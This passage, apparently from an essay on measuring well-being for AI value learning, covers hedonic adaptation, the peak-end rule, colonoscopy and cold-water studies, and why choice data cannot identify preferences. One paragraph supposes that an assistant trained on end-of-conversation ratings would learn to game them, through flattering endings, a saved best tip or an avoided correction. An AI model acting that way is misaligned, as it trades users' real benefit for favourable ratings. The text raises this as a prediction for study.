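The gap between moods and wishes would be less puzzling if the patients were unhappier than they said. They might overstate their happiness out of loyalty to the people who look after them, or to avoid seeming like complainers. Loewenstein, Ubel and colleagues tested for this in a telephone survey of people with Parkinson's disease. They told a randomly chosen half that the call came from their own clinic, and the other half that it came from university researchers asking local people about life satisfaction. The second group did not know that the caller knew about their illness.

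Both groups reported the same high satisfaction with life. The introduction did affect what people were thinking about, because answers about health and about life in general were more closely related in the group that heard from the clinic. The equal averages count against the idea that patients overstate their satisfaction to their doctors, but the comparison would not detect people who overstate it to every caller, or to themselves.

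A more difficult possibility is that patients use the rating scale differently. Someone who has spent months in hospital may rate an ordinary day an 8 because she now knows what a 2 is like, even though she feels no better than a healthy person who rates the same sort of day a 6. Within the model, we cannot distinguish this from real adaptation, because her answers follow r − b whether her feelings fade or she reports unchanged feelings relative to a moving standard. More ratings of her own life would not separate the two explanations.

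Researchers call this shift scale recalibration, and it does happen. Loewenstein and Ubel report that older people understand "perfect health" differently from younger people, and so report less decline than they otherwise would. To test whether recalibration explains the patients' good ratings, the researchers asked people with diabetes, people with emphysema and healthy people to rate one of the two illnesses on a scale from 0 to 100. Before doing so, everyone rated 26 other circumstances, including dandruff, a long commute, an unpleasant boss and quadriplegia.

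In *Are they really that happy?*, Lacey, Fagerlin and colleagues (2008) tested whether illness changes how patients use a rating scale, an effect called recalibration. All the groups rated the same list of hardships. If patients had recalibrated, they should have rated the other hardships higher than healthy people did, but they rated only their own illness higher. They also ranked their illness as less severe relative to the other items than healthy people did. A stretched scale cannot explain that difference, because stretching changes the numbers but preserves the order. The researchers concluded that the test ruled out recalibration.

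The evidence for that conclusion is convincing for judgments about illnesses, which is what people rated, but less direct for moods. A patient might rate dandruff and commutes on the same scale as everyone else but use a different one for her current mood. Newer work also suggests that researchers should check how people use the scale each time. Benjamin, Cooper, Heffetz and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, gave about 3,350 people online questions that should have the same answer for everyone. People used the scales in substantially different ways that were related to their demographics, and correcting for these differences changed some of the researchers' conclusions. Developers who train on ratings from many people could borrow the method, because differences in how raters use the scale otherwise end up in the reward function.

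### What the patients want besides good moods

If the patients report their moods accurately, either they want things other than a good mood or they are wrong about what health would do for them. Loewenstein and Ubel favour the first explanation, because illness takes away options that people value even if their mood recovers. People also take on projects that lower their average mood. In one study, people reported feeling happier while grocery shopping than while spending time with their children. Wine connoisseurs may enjoy an ordinary glass less than beginners do, but most would probably refuse to go back to a beginner's palate.

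A study of attitudes to dying measured how much life people would give up for a better death. Participants compared patients who each spent their last 30 days in intensive care. One patient had a bad death in four respects: pain, lack of control over daily surroundings, no part in treatment decisions and no support for the family. Participants shortened the life of a patient with a better death until the two lives seemed equally good. The median participant gave up between 7.2 and 7.7 months to improve just one of the four respects, and 8.3 months to improve all four.

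Loewenstein and Ubel take this as a challenge to the idea that the quality of a life is the sum of its moments, because people gave up many months of life to improve one. The argument isn't conclusive, since a month of agony could outweigh half a year of mild contentment. But people gave up about as much time for a say in treatment or support for the family as for relief from pain, which is hard to explain by the dying patient's moment-to-moment feelings. The amounts also fell in a narrow range, and people gave up only a little more time to fix everything at once. This suggests that they were expressing a general concern for a good death more than valuing each part of it separately. A learner should therefore be wary of treating 7.2 months as the exact value of anything.

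The patients may also be wrong about how they would feel. Riis and colleagues asked the dialysis patients to estimate what their moods would be if they had never had kidney trouble, and according to The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, they expected to be in a much better mood. But healthy people's measured moods were hardly better than the patients'. If colostomy patients make the same mistake, they would be giving up part of the 18 months for happiness they would not gain. However, Loewenstein and Ubel report that teaching people about adaptation did not reduce the sacrifices they would make to avoid a disability.

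Both explanations are probably true to some extent, and the median of 18 months doesn't distinguish between them. A patient who wants to swim without planning around a bag and a patient who wrongly expects to be more cheerful can give the same answer. An assistant that respects what people value should count the first wish in full and has some reason to discount the second.

### Why evolution might favour relative feelings

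Robson and Samuelson (2011), in *The evolution of decision and experienced utilities*, argue that natural selection could favour people who choose by one standard and feel by another. They describe evolution as designing people, which is shorthand for the spread of the utility functions that lead to the most offspring.

Their model puts two limits on feelings. Pleasure comes from physical processes in the brain, so it has a maximum and a minimum. People also have trouble distinguishing options whose utilities are very close, so they sometimes pick the worse one. Either limit would be harmless alone, but together they mean that people can distinguish only a limited number of levels of feeling, much as a thermometer has a fixed number of marks. A doctor's thermometer covers only a few degrees around body temperature, because spreading its marks over the temperatures of freezers and ovens would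 make a fever hard to see. For the same reason, selection favours feelings that respond strongly to the outcomes a person is likely to face now and weakly to the rest.

The model has two periods. In the first, a person makes a lasting choice, such as whether to move to California. In the second, she decides how to live wherever she is. Once she knows how the first choice turned out, her remaining possible outcomes cluster around a new level, and her feelings adjust to that level. In the simplest version, her utility in the second period is 1 if things go better than that level and 0 if they go worse. Each has a probability of one half, whether the move was a good idea or a bad one.

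If she could foresee this adjustment, she would have no reason to choose well in the first period, because every choice would lead to the same expected feeling. Selection therefore keeps her from foreseeing it, so she chooses as if the move will make a lasting difference to her happiness, although it won't. This matches Schkade and Kahneman's finding, which Robson and Samuelson cite, that people expect to be much happier in California even though the people who live there are no happier than people elsewhere.

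One of their examples shows how foreseeing adaptation would lead to a worse choice. A person chooses an investment x between 0 and 1, which lowers her fitness at first and raises it later. If early losses carry over in full to the second period, the total effect on her fitness is 2x − 2x². Someone who doesn't foresee her own adaptation chooses x = 0.5, which gives the maximum of 0.5. Someone who does foresee it ignores the early loss because she knows her feelings will adjust to it, so she chooses x = 1 and ends up with 0.

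Robson and Samuelson's model does not support the argument, sometimes made by psychologists, that people would choose better if they went by the feelings they will actually have. In the model, choosing this way can only reduce fitness. But Robson and Samuelson add that nobody is morally obliged to maximise fitness, and that without fitness as the goal they see little reason to single out either utility function as the right measure of welfare. They argue for what selection could produce under stated assumptions, without data on whether it did. The model is useful here mainly because it shows that mispredicting feelings does not prove a choice is mistaken, since a choice can be good by a standard other than how the person later feels.

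### Simulated learners with relative rewards

Computer simulations point to a different advantage. Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, put simple learning programs, or agents, in a grid of squares where one square holds food. An agent scores 1 point each time it is on the food square, loses a point on a poisoned one and gets nothing on most others. The score defines success. But the agent learns from a different signal, which the researchers set:

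signal = w₁ × reward + w₂ × (reward − expectation) + w₃ × (reward − aspiration)

The expectation is the agent's own current estimate of what an action is worth, so it rises with experience, as in habituation. The aspiration is a fixed target that the researchers chose. They searched for the weights that gave the highest lifetime scores. The table gives average scores for agents that used only one of the three parts.

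| Environment | Reward alone | Reward minus expectation | Reward minus aspiration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food stays put and the agent may stay with it | 1,322 | 1,447 | 2,097 |
| Agent lands on a random square after each visit to the food | 383 | 385 | 772 |
| Food moves every 1,250 steps | 840 | 1,483 | 2,669 |

An agent with an aspiration is dissatisfied with every empty square it visits, so it lowers its estimate for that square and tries somewhere new. The reward-only agent has no reason to prefer an unvisited square to one it has just left. When the food moves, the agent with an aspiration also leaves the old location sooner. Subtracting expectations made almost no difference in the second environment but helped a good deal in the third, where the best agent combined expectation and aspiration and scored 2,846. On this account, adaptation is most useful when the environment changes.

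Dubey and colleagues treat the learning signal as the agent's momentary happiness, which they acknowledge is a simplification. By that measure, the happiness of the agent that subtracts expectations rises slightly a few times when it first finds food, then stays level however much it collects, much like that of a person on the hedonic treadmill. An aspiration that is too high makes an agent miserable and lowers its score, while one that is too low leaves it content on empty squares, where it may never find the food.

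The comparison somewhat favoured relative rewards, because the reward-only agents explored mainly by occasional random moves. Programmers can also encourage exploration in other ways, such as a bonus for novelty. The simulations show that relative rewards can help a simple learner, which makes it plausible that evolution used them, but other methods might have worked as well.

A more recent proposal goes further and makes improvement itself the goal. Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, asks how an agent could choose its own goals, and suggests that it should seek positive prediction errors, which are outcomes better than it expected. When he adds up the expected errors along a path, the intermediate terms cancel, as the yearly baselines did in the adaptation model. What remains is

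expected total surprise = true value − estimated value

Once an agent knows exactly how good something is, the right-hand side is zero and the agent is no longer attracted to it. In Gershman's maze example, an agent that maximises ordinary value would stay at the rewarding exit for ever if the game allowed it, while one that seeks surprise moves on to a goal it has not yet mastered. He also considers a mixture, in which the agent subtracts only part of the estimated value. This has the same form as partial adaptation, with the estimated value in place of the baseline b.

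In experiments he cites, people usually prefer payments that rise over time, even when the total is lower, and they report more satisfaction with rising sequences. The adaptation model also ranks the rising sequence higher, at 16.1 against 7.1. In a gambling task, people's momentary well-being closely followed their recent prediction errors. But in *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*, Blain and Rutledge (2020) varied the size of rewards independently of their probability, so that only prediction errors about probability helped people choose better. Happiness followed those errors, not surprises about reward size. So r − b is at best a first approximation to momentary happiness, even in a laboratory game.

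### Agents whose rewards do not fade

A standard reinforcement learner has nothing like the hedonic treadmill in its reward. In the first of the grid environments, the reward-only agent gets 1 point for every step on the food square, no matter how many it has already taken, so it stays there for the rest of its lifetime.

A reinforcement learning agent learns by comparing the reward it gets with the reward it predicted, and these errors shrink towards zero as its predictions improve. But it chooses by its estimates of value, which stay high after the errors have shrunk. *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2015) uses this distinction to separate happiness from reward. Adding a positive constant to every reward raises an agent's total but leaves its problem essentially unchanged, so the total cannot be a good measure of happiness. The paper instead defines happiness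 relative to what the agent expects. In its example, Mary receives a free drink together with bad news. The drink is a small reward, but her expected future has become much worse, so by this definition she is unhappy. An agent that already knows its environment well can be happy only through luck, so its happiness averages out to zero.

This suggests a way to understand the colostomy patients without assuming they are confused. If human moods behave somewhat like prediction errors and human choices somewhat like estimates of value, then a patient who has lived with a colostomy for years is no longer surprised by it, and her mood is normal. She can still value life without a colostomy as highly as ever, and be willing to give up 18 months of life to be rid of it. The evidence for this comparison comes mostly from short games with small stakes, so the comparison may not hold for years of illness.

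The contrast also shows how a value learner could arrive at the figure of 400. Suppose it collects people's reports of how they feel in the first year after a promotion, which average 10, and stores that average as the reward for being promoted. A fixed reward function then assigns 10 to every later year too, although people's reports would soon fall to 8, then 6.4, and eventually almost nothing. The system might instead learn that moods are highest just after a change. It would then recommend one promotion or purchase after another, each of which raises the baseline for the next.

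Adding the baseline to the learner's description of the world would avoid this mistake. *Hedonic Loops and Taming RL*, a forum post about the control of learned behaviour, notes in a footnote that for a creature on a hedonic treadmill, the utility function must cover either the current state of adaptation or the whole history of states, and that either option makes the problem much larger. In the simple model, b is an average of everything the person has lived through, weighted towards the recent past. Two people with the same job, house and health are then in different states if one used to have more and the other less, and a learner that sees only their present circumstances cannot tell those states apart.

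## Remembered utility: how ratings given afterwards differ from the experience

The dialysis patients recorded their moods every 90 minutes for a week, which few people would do for a website or an app. Most ratings that a value learner can collect are single numbers that people give to a whole experience after it ends. These ratings measure remembered utility, which differs in a fairly regular way from the sum of what people felt during the experience.

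According to the peak-end rule, a person's later rating of an experience lies close to the average of how she felt at its most intense moment and at its end. Duration neglect means that the length of the experience has little or no effect of its own on the rating. In *Duration Neglect in Retrospective Evaluations of Affective Episodes*, Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993) tested both ideas on 32 students, who watched six pleasant and six unpleasant film clips. Each student saw one version of each clip, either a short one or one about three times as long. The students moved a slider to show how they felt from second to second, then rated each clip as a whole.

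The longer unpleasant clips did get worse ratings, because the students' feelings worsened as the clips went on. Once Fredrickson and Kahneman controlled for the peak and the final feeling, the correlation between length and rating fell almost to zero (0.06 for pleasant clips and −0.02 for unpleasant ones). The students had noticed the difference in length but made little use of it in their ratings. A long clip of waves breaking on a beach scored lower for pleasure than the short version, 45 against 51 out of 100, although students enjoyed the extra seconds while they watched them. Experienced utility is a sum, so those extra seconds would have raised it.

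### Ninety seconds of cold water or sixty

Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993), in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, tested whether people would choose more pain because they remembered it as less. Thirty-two male students held one hand in painfully cold water for a short trial and the other for a long trial, and some did the long trial first. The short trial lasted 60 seconds at 14 °C. The long trial began the same way but continued for another 30 seconds while the experimenters gradually warmed the water to 15 °C, which most students found less painful but still unpleasant.

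The students then chose which trial to repeat, and 22 of the 32 (69 per cent) chose the long one, even though the short one involved less pain overall. The students had also turned a dial to show their discomfort. For 21 of them, discomfort fell by at least 2 points out of 14 during the last 30 seconds, and 17 of those 21 chose the long trial. The other 11 felt little or no relief, and they split 6 to 5 in favour of the short trial. The peak-end rule predicts this too, because for those 11 students both trials had about the same peak and the same end. The groups are small, but Kahneman and colleagues repeated the experiment without the dial, and 24 of 37 people chose the long trial.

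On average, the students knew that the long trial had lasted longer but remembered it as causing less discomfort overall. Kahneman and colleagues call the choice a mistake. They doubt that anyone offered a dry towel after 60 seconds would have kept a hand in the water, though they didn't test this.

People choose what to repeat partly by memory, so the experiment matters for learning from choices as well as from ratings. A learner that fitted the Bradley-Terry model to these 32 choices would place the long trial about 0.8 points above the short one. If Kahneman and colleagues are right about the towel, a learner fitted to the choices the same students would make at the 60-second mark would rank the short trial higher.

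### Colonoscopies

Patients show a similar pattern with pain they did not volunteer for. Redelmeier and Kahneman studied 154 people having a colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel, and 133 having lithotripsy, which breaks up kidney stones. The colonoscopy patients reported their pain every 60 seconds during procedures that lasted from 4 to 69 minutes. Their later ratings followed the pain at its worst and in the last few minutes. The length of the procedure made no significant difference to ratings given right afterwards or a month later. The doctors and nurses in the room, who did not see the patients' ratings, also neglected duration in their own.

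Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003), in *Memories of colonoscopy*, then randomly assigned 682 patients to a standard procedure or an extended one, in which the doctor let the tip of the instrument rest in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing it. Patients did not know which version they had. Those who had the extended procedure reported less pain in the final minutes (1.7 against 2.5 out of 10) and remembered less discomfort overall (4.4 against 4.9). When they ranked the colonoscopy against seven other unpleasant experiences, 8 per cent put it last, compared with 14 per cent of the standard group.

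The effect on behaviour is less certain. Over a median of 5.3 years, 53 per cent of the extended group and 48 per cent of the standard group came back for another colonoscopy, a difference that could easily be due to chance. After adjusting for earlier colonoscopies, the reason for the procedure and what the doctor found, Redelmeier and colleagues estimated that the longer ending raised the odds of returning by 41 per cent, with a confidence interval from 2 to 96 per cent.

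This trial shows that a gentler ending makes patients remember a procedure more favourably. Its figures don't quite show that patients prefer more pain to less, though people often cite it for that. The extended procedures took less than a minute longer on average. Multiplying average pain by average length gives about 97 point-minutes for the extended group and 99 for the standard group, so the group with the more favourable memories had not suffered noticeably more overall. The ratings correlated most strongly with average pain (0.56), then with peak pain (0.44) and final pain (0.33), and hardly at all with duration (0.10), so the peak-end rule was not the best summary of them.

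### The same minutes, summed and averaged

In an earlier study, Varey and Kahneman showed people series of discomfort ratings, on a scale from 0 to 10, that another person had supposedly given during an unpleasant experience. People judged the series 2-5-8-4 to be less unpleasant than 2-5-8, although it contains the whole shorter series and then more discomfort. In the table, each number stands for one minute of pain, and two more episodes are included for comparison.

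| Pain in each minute | Sum | Peak-end average | Average of all minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 5, 8 | 15 | 8 | 5 |
| 2, 5, 8, 4 | 19 | 6 | 4.75 |
| 2, 5, 8, 4, 1 | 20 | 4.5 | 4 |
| 2, 5, 6 | 13 | 6 | 4.33 |

The four-minute episode has more total pain than the first one (19 against 15) but a better peak-end average (6 against 8). Adding a fifth, mild minute produces the most total pain of the four episodes and the best score on both averages.

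The last column matters because the colonoscopy patients' ratings followed average pain more closely than peak or final pain. A plain average falls whenever the added minute is milder than the average so far. The reversal can therefore occur even if the peak-end rule isn't exactly right, as long as people average over an experience in some way instead of adding it up.

The second and fourth episodes have the same peak-end score, but one improved its score by adding a minute of pain and the other by making the worst minute less painful. A learner that receives only the score cannot distinguish these improvements, even though adding a minute of pain raises the total pain and easing the worst minute lowers it.

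### How general the rule is

*All's well that ends (and peaks) well?* (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2022) is a meta-analysis of 174 effect sizes. The peak-end score had a correlation of 0.58 with later ratings, accounting for about a third of their variation. The first moment and the least intense moment predicted ratings less well, and duration had essentially no effect. But the average of the whole experience predicted ratings about as well as the peak-end score did, and the two are hard to separate because a more intense peak also raises the average. In *Mental effort and discomfort*, a study of a demanding mental task, the average, the peak and the end each explained some variation in later ratings that the other two didn't, while the total explained none.

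The rule works less well for longer stretches of life. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* reviews the conditions under which it holds and describes research in which three national samples rated whole days. The best predictor of those ratings was the average of people's feelings, weighted by how long each lasted, and people largely ignored how the day had ended. The influence of peaks and ends also fades with time. Somewhere between three and seven weeks after an event, people start to rely more on what they know about events of that kind than on the details of the event itself.

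*If you were happy and you know it, clap your hands!* (Scharbert, Utesch and colleagues, 2025) tested the peak-end rule on well-being in everyday life and found that its strength depended on whether the question was global or more specific. Morewedge and colleagues (2009) found that people do take duration into account when they judge something familiar, such as a ringing telephone or their usual commute. The rule therefore applies best to a distinct and fairly unfamiliar episode that a person rates soon after it ends.

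### Ratings as training data

A star rating at the end of a conversation with an AI system fits that description reasonably well, although most of these conversations are much less intense than a colonoscopy and the evidence for mild episodes is weaker. Suppose one user spends fifty minutes trying fixes that fail before the assistant suggests one that works, while another gets the same fix in five minutes, and both give five stars. If duration neglect holds here, training on the stars would barely reward a system for saving the first user 45 minutes.

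The same system would get higher ratings for a pleasant ending. It could save its best suggestion for last, close with praise and a tidy summary, or follow a frustrating stretch with something easy. Ending on an unwelcome correction, even a useful one, would lower its ratings. This is a prediction from experiments on people, none of which trained an AI system. To test it, researchers would have to compare final ratings with how users felt or how much they got done during the conversation, and check whether training on the ratings makes the two diverge.

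Whether a session counts as an ending depends on whether the user expects another. Fredrickson and Kahneman describe an experiment in which people talked with a new acquaintance in three half-hour sessions. Those who believed the contact was over gave the relationship ratings close to how they had felt during the last session. The last session had no such influence on those who expected to meet again. The most recent exchange with an assistant may therefore affect a user's rating more when the user has finished with the assistant than when they are in the middle of a long project.

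Product reviews also measure remembered utility, but people often write them weeks or months after the experience. After a year, the house buyer's four-star rating may depend more on her general beliefs about houses with gardens than on how she felt on any particular evening in her own.

Comparisons of finished transcripts are a less obvious case, because the rater usually reads someone else's conversation and has no feelings of her own to remember. But Varey and Kahneman's participants also judged another person's experience from a written record, and they gave the last number too much weight. A rater may likewise prefer a transcript with a better ending even if it includes more trouble for the user. However, she can see how long a transcript is and reread the middle, and developers often ask her about accuracy or helpfulness, not feelings. The ending deserves extra weight for those questions,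 since a conversation that ends with the right answer has helped the user. But a single score does not show whether the ending solved the problem or merely felt good.

### Whether memory deserves weight

The case against using remembered utility is that it leaves out most of what the person went through. An hour of steady pain involves six times as much suffering as ten minutes of it, but people may remember it as hardly worse. An assistant that scheduled treatments by remembered utility would have little reason to pick the shorter of two painful treatments.

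One reply is that memories affect what people later feel and do. After a half-hour procedure, a patient may dread the next one for years or refuse to have it. In the colonoscopy trial, 45 per cent of those who ranked the procedure as the worst experience on the list returned for another, compared with 64 per cent of those who ranked it as the best. If a better memory brings more people back for cancer screening, it may be worth a few minutes of mild discomfort. This is a good reason to care about memory, but it doesn't require a separate standard of value, because someone who counts only experienced utility can include the dread and the later illness in the sum.

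Kahneman and colleagues expect that few patients would consent beforehand to extra pain for the sake of a better memory. But their results imply that patients who had been through both the shorter and longer versions would usually choose to repeat the longer one. People generally give more weight to a choice based on experience than to one based on a description. Kahneman and colleagues leave open which preference should count.

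Armitage (2025), in *Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak‐End Rule*, argues that doctors who extend a procedure without saying why fail to respect the patient's autonomy, because she cannot refuse something she doesn't know about. Telling her might weaken the effect, but the colonoscopy trial did not test this. Armitage also treats the higher return rate as established, though the unadjusted figures don't establish it. He suggests that reducing pain at the peak might do more good than adding a milder ending. In the table, lowering the worst minute from 8 to 6 improves every column, so a system that can do this doesn't have to choose between memory and experience.

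People may also care about the shape of a life for its own sake. In the end-of-life study by Bryce and others (2004), people said they would give up months of life for a better final month. Memory cannot explain this as it explains the cold-water choices, because a dying patient will not look back on her last month. The participants also could not easily overlook duration, since they gave their answers in months. They may still have given the ending too much weight, as Varey and Kahneman's participants did when they judged someone else's experience from a summary. But the study is better evidence that people value good endings than any star rating is, because participants had to say how much time they would give up for one.

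A designer could apply the same check to ratings by telling people how long each experience lasted and how much discomfort it contained, then asking again. Someone who still prefers the longer episode has some claim to be expressing a value, while someone who switches was relying on an incomplete memory. One of the cold-water students reconsidered without being asked. After working out which trial had lasted longer, he muttered that his choice "doesn't seem to make much sense."

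## Why choice data cannot show which baseline counts

The cold-water student's remark revealed something that his choice did not. A value learner usually observes only the choice, so it has to assume how well people turn what they value into what they do. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that no amount of observed behaviour can show whether that assumption is correct.

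### A planner and a reward function

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by two things. Her reward function, R, gives a number to each action in each situation. Her planner, p, is the procedure that turns R into behaviour, errors and biases included. Her behaviour is a policy, π, which lists what she does in every situation, so

p(R) = π

In the easiest version of the task, the learner already knows the person's whole policy π and how the world responds to each action, so it can predict everything the person will do. It only has to infer p and R from π, but any pair that produces π is compatible with the evidence.

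Their first theorem is that for every policy and every reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always output that policy. A man who always orders tea may love tea, or he may love coffee and have a planner that always orders tea. The theorem is general and easy to prove because it assumes nothing about the planner.

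Armstrong and Mindermann also measure the harm this ignorance could do in terms of regret, the reward an agent misses by not following the best policy. Using a result by Everitt and colleagues, they show that whatever policy the learner adopts, there is a reward function it cannot rule out under which its regret is at least half the largest possible. This is a worst case and doesn't mean that a learner will usually do so badly.

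Several reward functions can explain the same optimal behaviour. Researchers can remove much of that ambiguity by watching the person in more environments. This doesn't work when her planner is unknown, because a different planner can explain whatever she does in the new environments too.

### Why simplicity does not help

Any set of data fits many theories, and scientists usually deal with this by preferring simple ones. A learner could likewise prefer the planner and reward function with the shortest joint description. Armstrong and Mindermann measure this by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the pair. They then look at three pairs that nobody would accept as an account of a person:

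- The reward function is zero everywhere, and the planner always outputs π.
- The reward function gives 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else, and the planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The reward function gives −1 to whatever she does and 0 to everything else, and the planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Running any compatible planner on its reward function produces π, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than π. Each pair on the list consists of π and a few extra lines of code. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that, in a reasonable programming language, these pairs are at most a constant c longer than the shortest compatible pair. A language is reasonable if the operations that build these pairs lengthen the program by at most c. The result needs this condition because someone could invent a language in which the single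 character "0" stands for the correct pair.

"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" also proves that simplicity cannot distinguish a person's values from their exact opposite. Any planner and reward function that together fit the person's behaviour can both be reversed, so that the reward function penalises what it used to reward and the planner seeks out penalties. The behaviour stays the same, and in a reasonable language the lengths of the two descriptions differ by at most a constant, c.

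These proofs leave open whether the correct pair is just as short. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is longer, and they give arguments but no proof. A sensible account of a person has to include the strength of each bias in each situation. For example, irrelevant numbers, such as the last digits of a social security number, change what people will pay, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The account also has to include a position on what is rational where people disagree. People gave Slovic and Tversky different answers to a well-known puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. None of this information can be inferred from π, so including it makes the description longer.

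Designers of working systems rule out the absurd pairs by hand, but even this requires a normative assumption about which parts of behaviour express value and which are error. The pairs that are not absurd pose a more serious difficulty.

### Three readings of one mug

Consider again the woman who will pay up to 3 dollars for a mug and, once she owns it, will not sell it for less than 6. Suppose that money counts at face value and that she considers each trade on its own. At least three sensible pairs fit her behaviour:

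- She plans soundly, and not losing things is part of what she values. Having a mug is worth 3 dollars to her, and parting with one costs her a further 3.
- Her planner overweights losses. A mug is worth 3 dollars, but she counts it double when she would have to give it up.
- Her planner underweights gains. A mug is worth 6 dollars, but she counts it at half when she would acquire it.

On every reading, she buys a mug below 3 dollars, sells one above 6, and, when offered either a mug or cash, takes the mug if the cash is less than 3 dollars. The chooser experiments therefore do not distinguish the readings either, although they were good evidence against other explanations of the gap between buying and selling prices.

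Now suppose that mugs trade at 4.50 dollars and that an assistant can buy or sell one on her behalf.

| Reading | Value of a mug | If she has no mug | If she has a mug |
|---|---|---|---|
| She values not losing things | 3, and a further 3 lost on parting with it | Don't buy | Keep it |
| She overweights losses | 3 | Don't buy | Sell it |
| She underweights gains | 6 | Buy one | Keep it |

Suppose an assistant can buy or sell a mug for someone. It would leave her 1.50 better off by selling a mug she owns if she overweights losses, or by buying her one when she has none if she underweights gains. She would have refused both trades. The assistant makes the choices she would make only if it assumes that she values not losing things.

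Each reading also implies a choice of baseline. An assistant values the mug as a non-owner would if it corrects for overweighted losses, and as an owner would if it corrects for underweighted gains. Under the remaining reading, it uses whichever baseline she happens to have.

There are many more readings between these. Let v be the value of the mug, g the weight her planner gives to gaining it and l the weight it gives to losing it. Her two prices show only that

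g × v = 3 and l × v = 6

Any positive value v for the mug fits her choices, with gains weighted by g = 3/v and losses by l = 6/v. For example, the mug could be worth 4.50 dollars to her if she weights gains at two-thirds and losses at four-thirds. Her choices fix only the ratio l/g, which is 2. Setting g to 1 and calling l "loss aversion" is a convention chosen before the learner sees any data, and it makes the mug worth 3 dollars. A preference for simplicity hardly helps, since each reading needs a value for the mug, a number for the gap and a rule for applying it.

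When choices involve risk, an agent can look loss-averse even if neither its reward function nor its planner contains any loss aversion. In *Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States*, Chen (2026) studies an agent that plans perfectly and values points at face value, but is permanently ruined if its stock falls to zero. At each step, it can take 1 point for sure or a gamble with a 65 per cent chance of winning 24 points and a 35 per cent chance of losing 30. The gamble is worth 5.1 points on average, but the agent still takes the sure point whenever it has fewer than about 30, because losing the gamble would ruin it.

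Even far from ruin, losing the gamble lowers the agent's expected future reward by about 2.23 times as much as winning raises it, though the loss is only 1.25 times the gain. This is close to the median λ of 2.25 that Tversky and Kahneman found, but Chen warns against equating the two numbers and does not claim to explain human behaviour. The result is more relevant to a household one unpaid bill from eviction than to a woman selling a mug, who is not risking ruin. A learner whose model of the world omits eviction may mistake that household's caution for a taste or a bias.

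### Inferring biases and preferences together

If a fixed assumption about the planner is risky, a learner could estimate the person's biases along with her preferences. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) does this for people who give in to temptation. In its model, a reward d steps away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, so nearby rewards can become disproportionately attractive. The learner starts with a range of possible preferences, beliefs, values of k and levels of noise, and uses Bayes' rule to find which combinations best explain what someone does.

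In one example, Alice takes the shortest route towards a vegetarian café but stops to eat at a donut shop on the way. The learner infers that either her choices are very noisy or she prefers the café but didn't foresee the temptation. In another, someone eats at the donut shop twice and at the café once. The learner assigns a 59 per cent probability to her preferring the café, while a model that doesn't allow for unforeseen temptation infers that she prefers donuts. When Evans and colleagues asked 120 people to explain journeys like Alice's, they rated temptation the most plausible explanation.

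The normative assumption here is that Alice values the utility before discounting, and that the discounting is an error. Someone who thinks a donut within reach really is better than a distant salad could fit the same journeys without calling anything an error. The 120 judges' agreement shows that people share the assumption, but not that it can be derived from behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that their theorem applies to people too, so when people agree about each other's irrationality, they must be using shared assumptions beyond a preference for simple explanations.

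The same method would infer from the woman's mug trades that she weights losses twice as heavily as gains. It would value the mug at 3 dollars if the programmer had fixed the weight on gains at 1, and at 6 dollars if the programmer had fixed the weight on losses at 1. The mug's inferred value therefore depends on which weight the programmer treats as unbiased, because the data determine only the size of the bias.

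*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) reports simulations in which known biases can even make a person's behaviour more informative. When one simulated driver plans seven steps ahead, he merges into traffic in much the same way under all four reward functions tested, so a learner finds out almost nothing about which one he has. When he plans only three steps ahead, he sometimes leaves the road to overtake if speed matters enough to him. The learner then gains about half the information it needs to identify his reward function.

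These gains depend on the learner modelling the bias correctly. Treating a biased person as merely noisy could be worse than ignoring her behaviour and keeping the initial guess. In many cases, though, a learner that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength still did better than one that assumed only noise.

In 20 small random environments, Chan and colleagues found that every bias they tried except loss aversion had at least one strength at which the person's behaviour was more informative than perfectly rational behaviour. They represented loss aversion by replacing each positive reward r with log(1 + r) and each negative one with −c × log(1 + |r|), where a larger c means more loss aversion. They note that this is equivalent to planning perfectly with the transformed rewards. A person who truly valued outcomes that way would behave identically, so whether the transformation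 belongs to the planner or the reward function is a matter of labelling.

Chan and colleagues' simulation has a right answer only because they chose a reward function, r, and treated it as the true one. They simulated people partly because nobody has independent access to a real person's reward function to check the inference against.

### Evidence other than choices

A learner could also use what people say about their choices, how they feel afterwards or how their brains produce the choices. Armstrong and Mindermann discuss the use of brain processes with a poker example in which Alice calls Bob's bet. She may want the money and judge from the cards that her hand is probably better. Or she may want Bob to win, to flatter him, and judge from his confident play that his hand is better. The two reward functions are exact opposites, but Alice calls in both cases.

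If Alice were a computer program, we could read her code to see whether she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when it is above half, or estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls when it is below half. But this works only if the variable named "chance of winning" really represents that chance, and the parts of a brain have no labels. Studying a brain this way therefore requires the normative assumption that researchers have correctly identified which processes represent goals and which represent beliefs or errors.

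If a brain scan showed that selling the mug triggers a fear response, that might explain the factor of 2, but someone would still have to decide whether the fear distorts the woman's judgment or is something she reasonably wants to avoid.

Asking her directly is easier, and it assumes, plausibly, that her judgment of her own choices has authority. But her answer may depend on when and how someone asks. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that even the order of questions changes how people assess their own values, and that people have blind spots about their biases. A learner that checks her mood after the sale assumes that what matters is how she feels, and the colostomy patients show how much this can leave out.

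Despite their result, Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few explicit assumptions about planners and rewards would let a learner infer the rest from enough data. For the mug, it would be enough to specify whether the weight on gains, the weight on losses or neither is an error.

### Models that are slightly wrong

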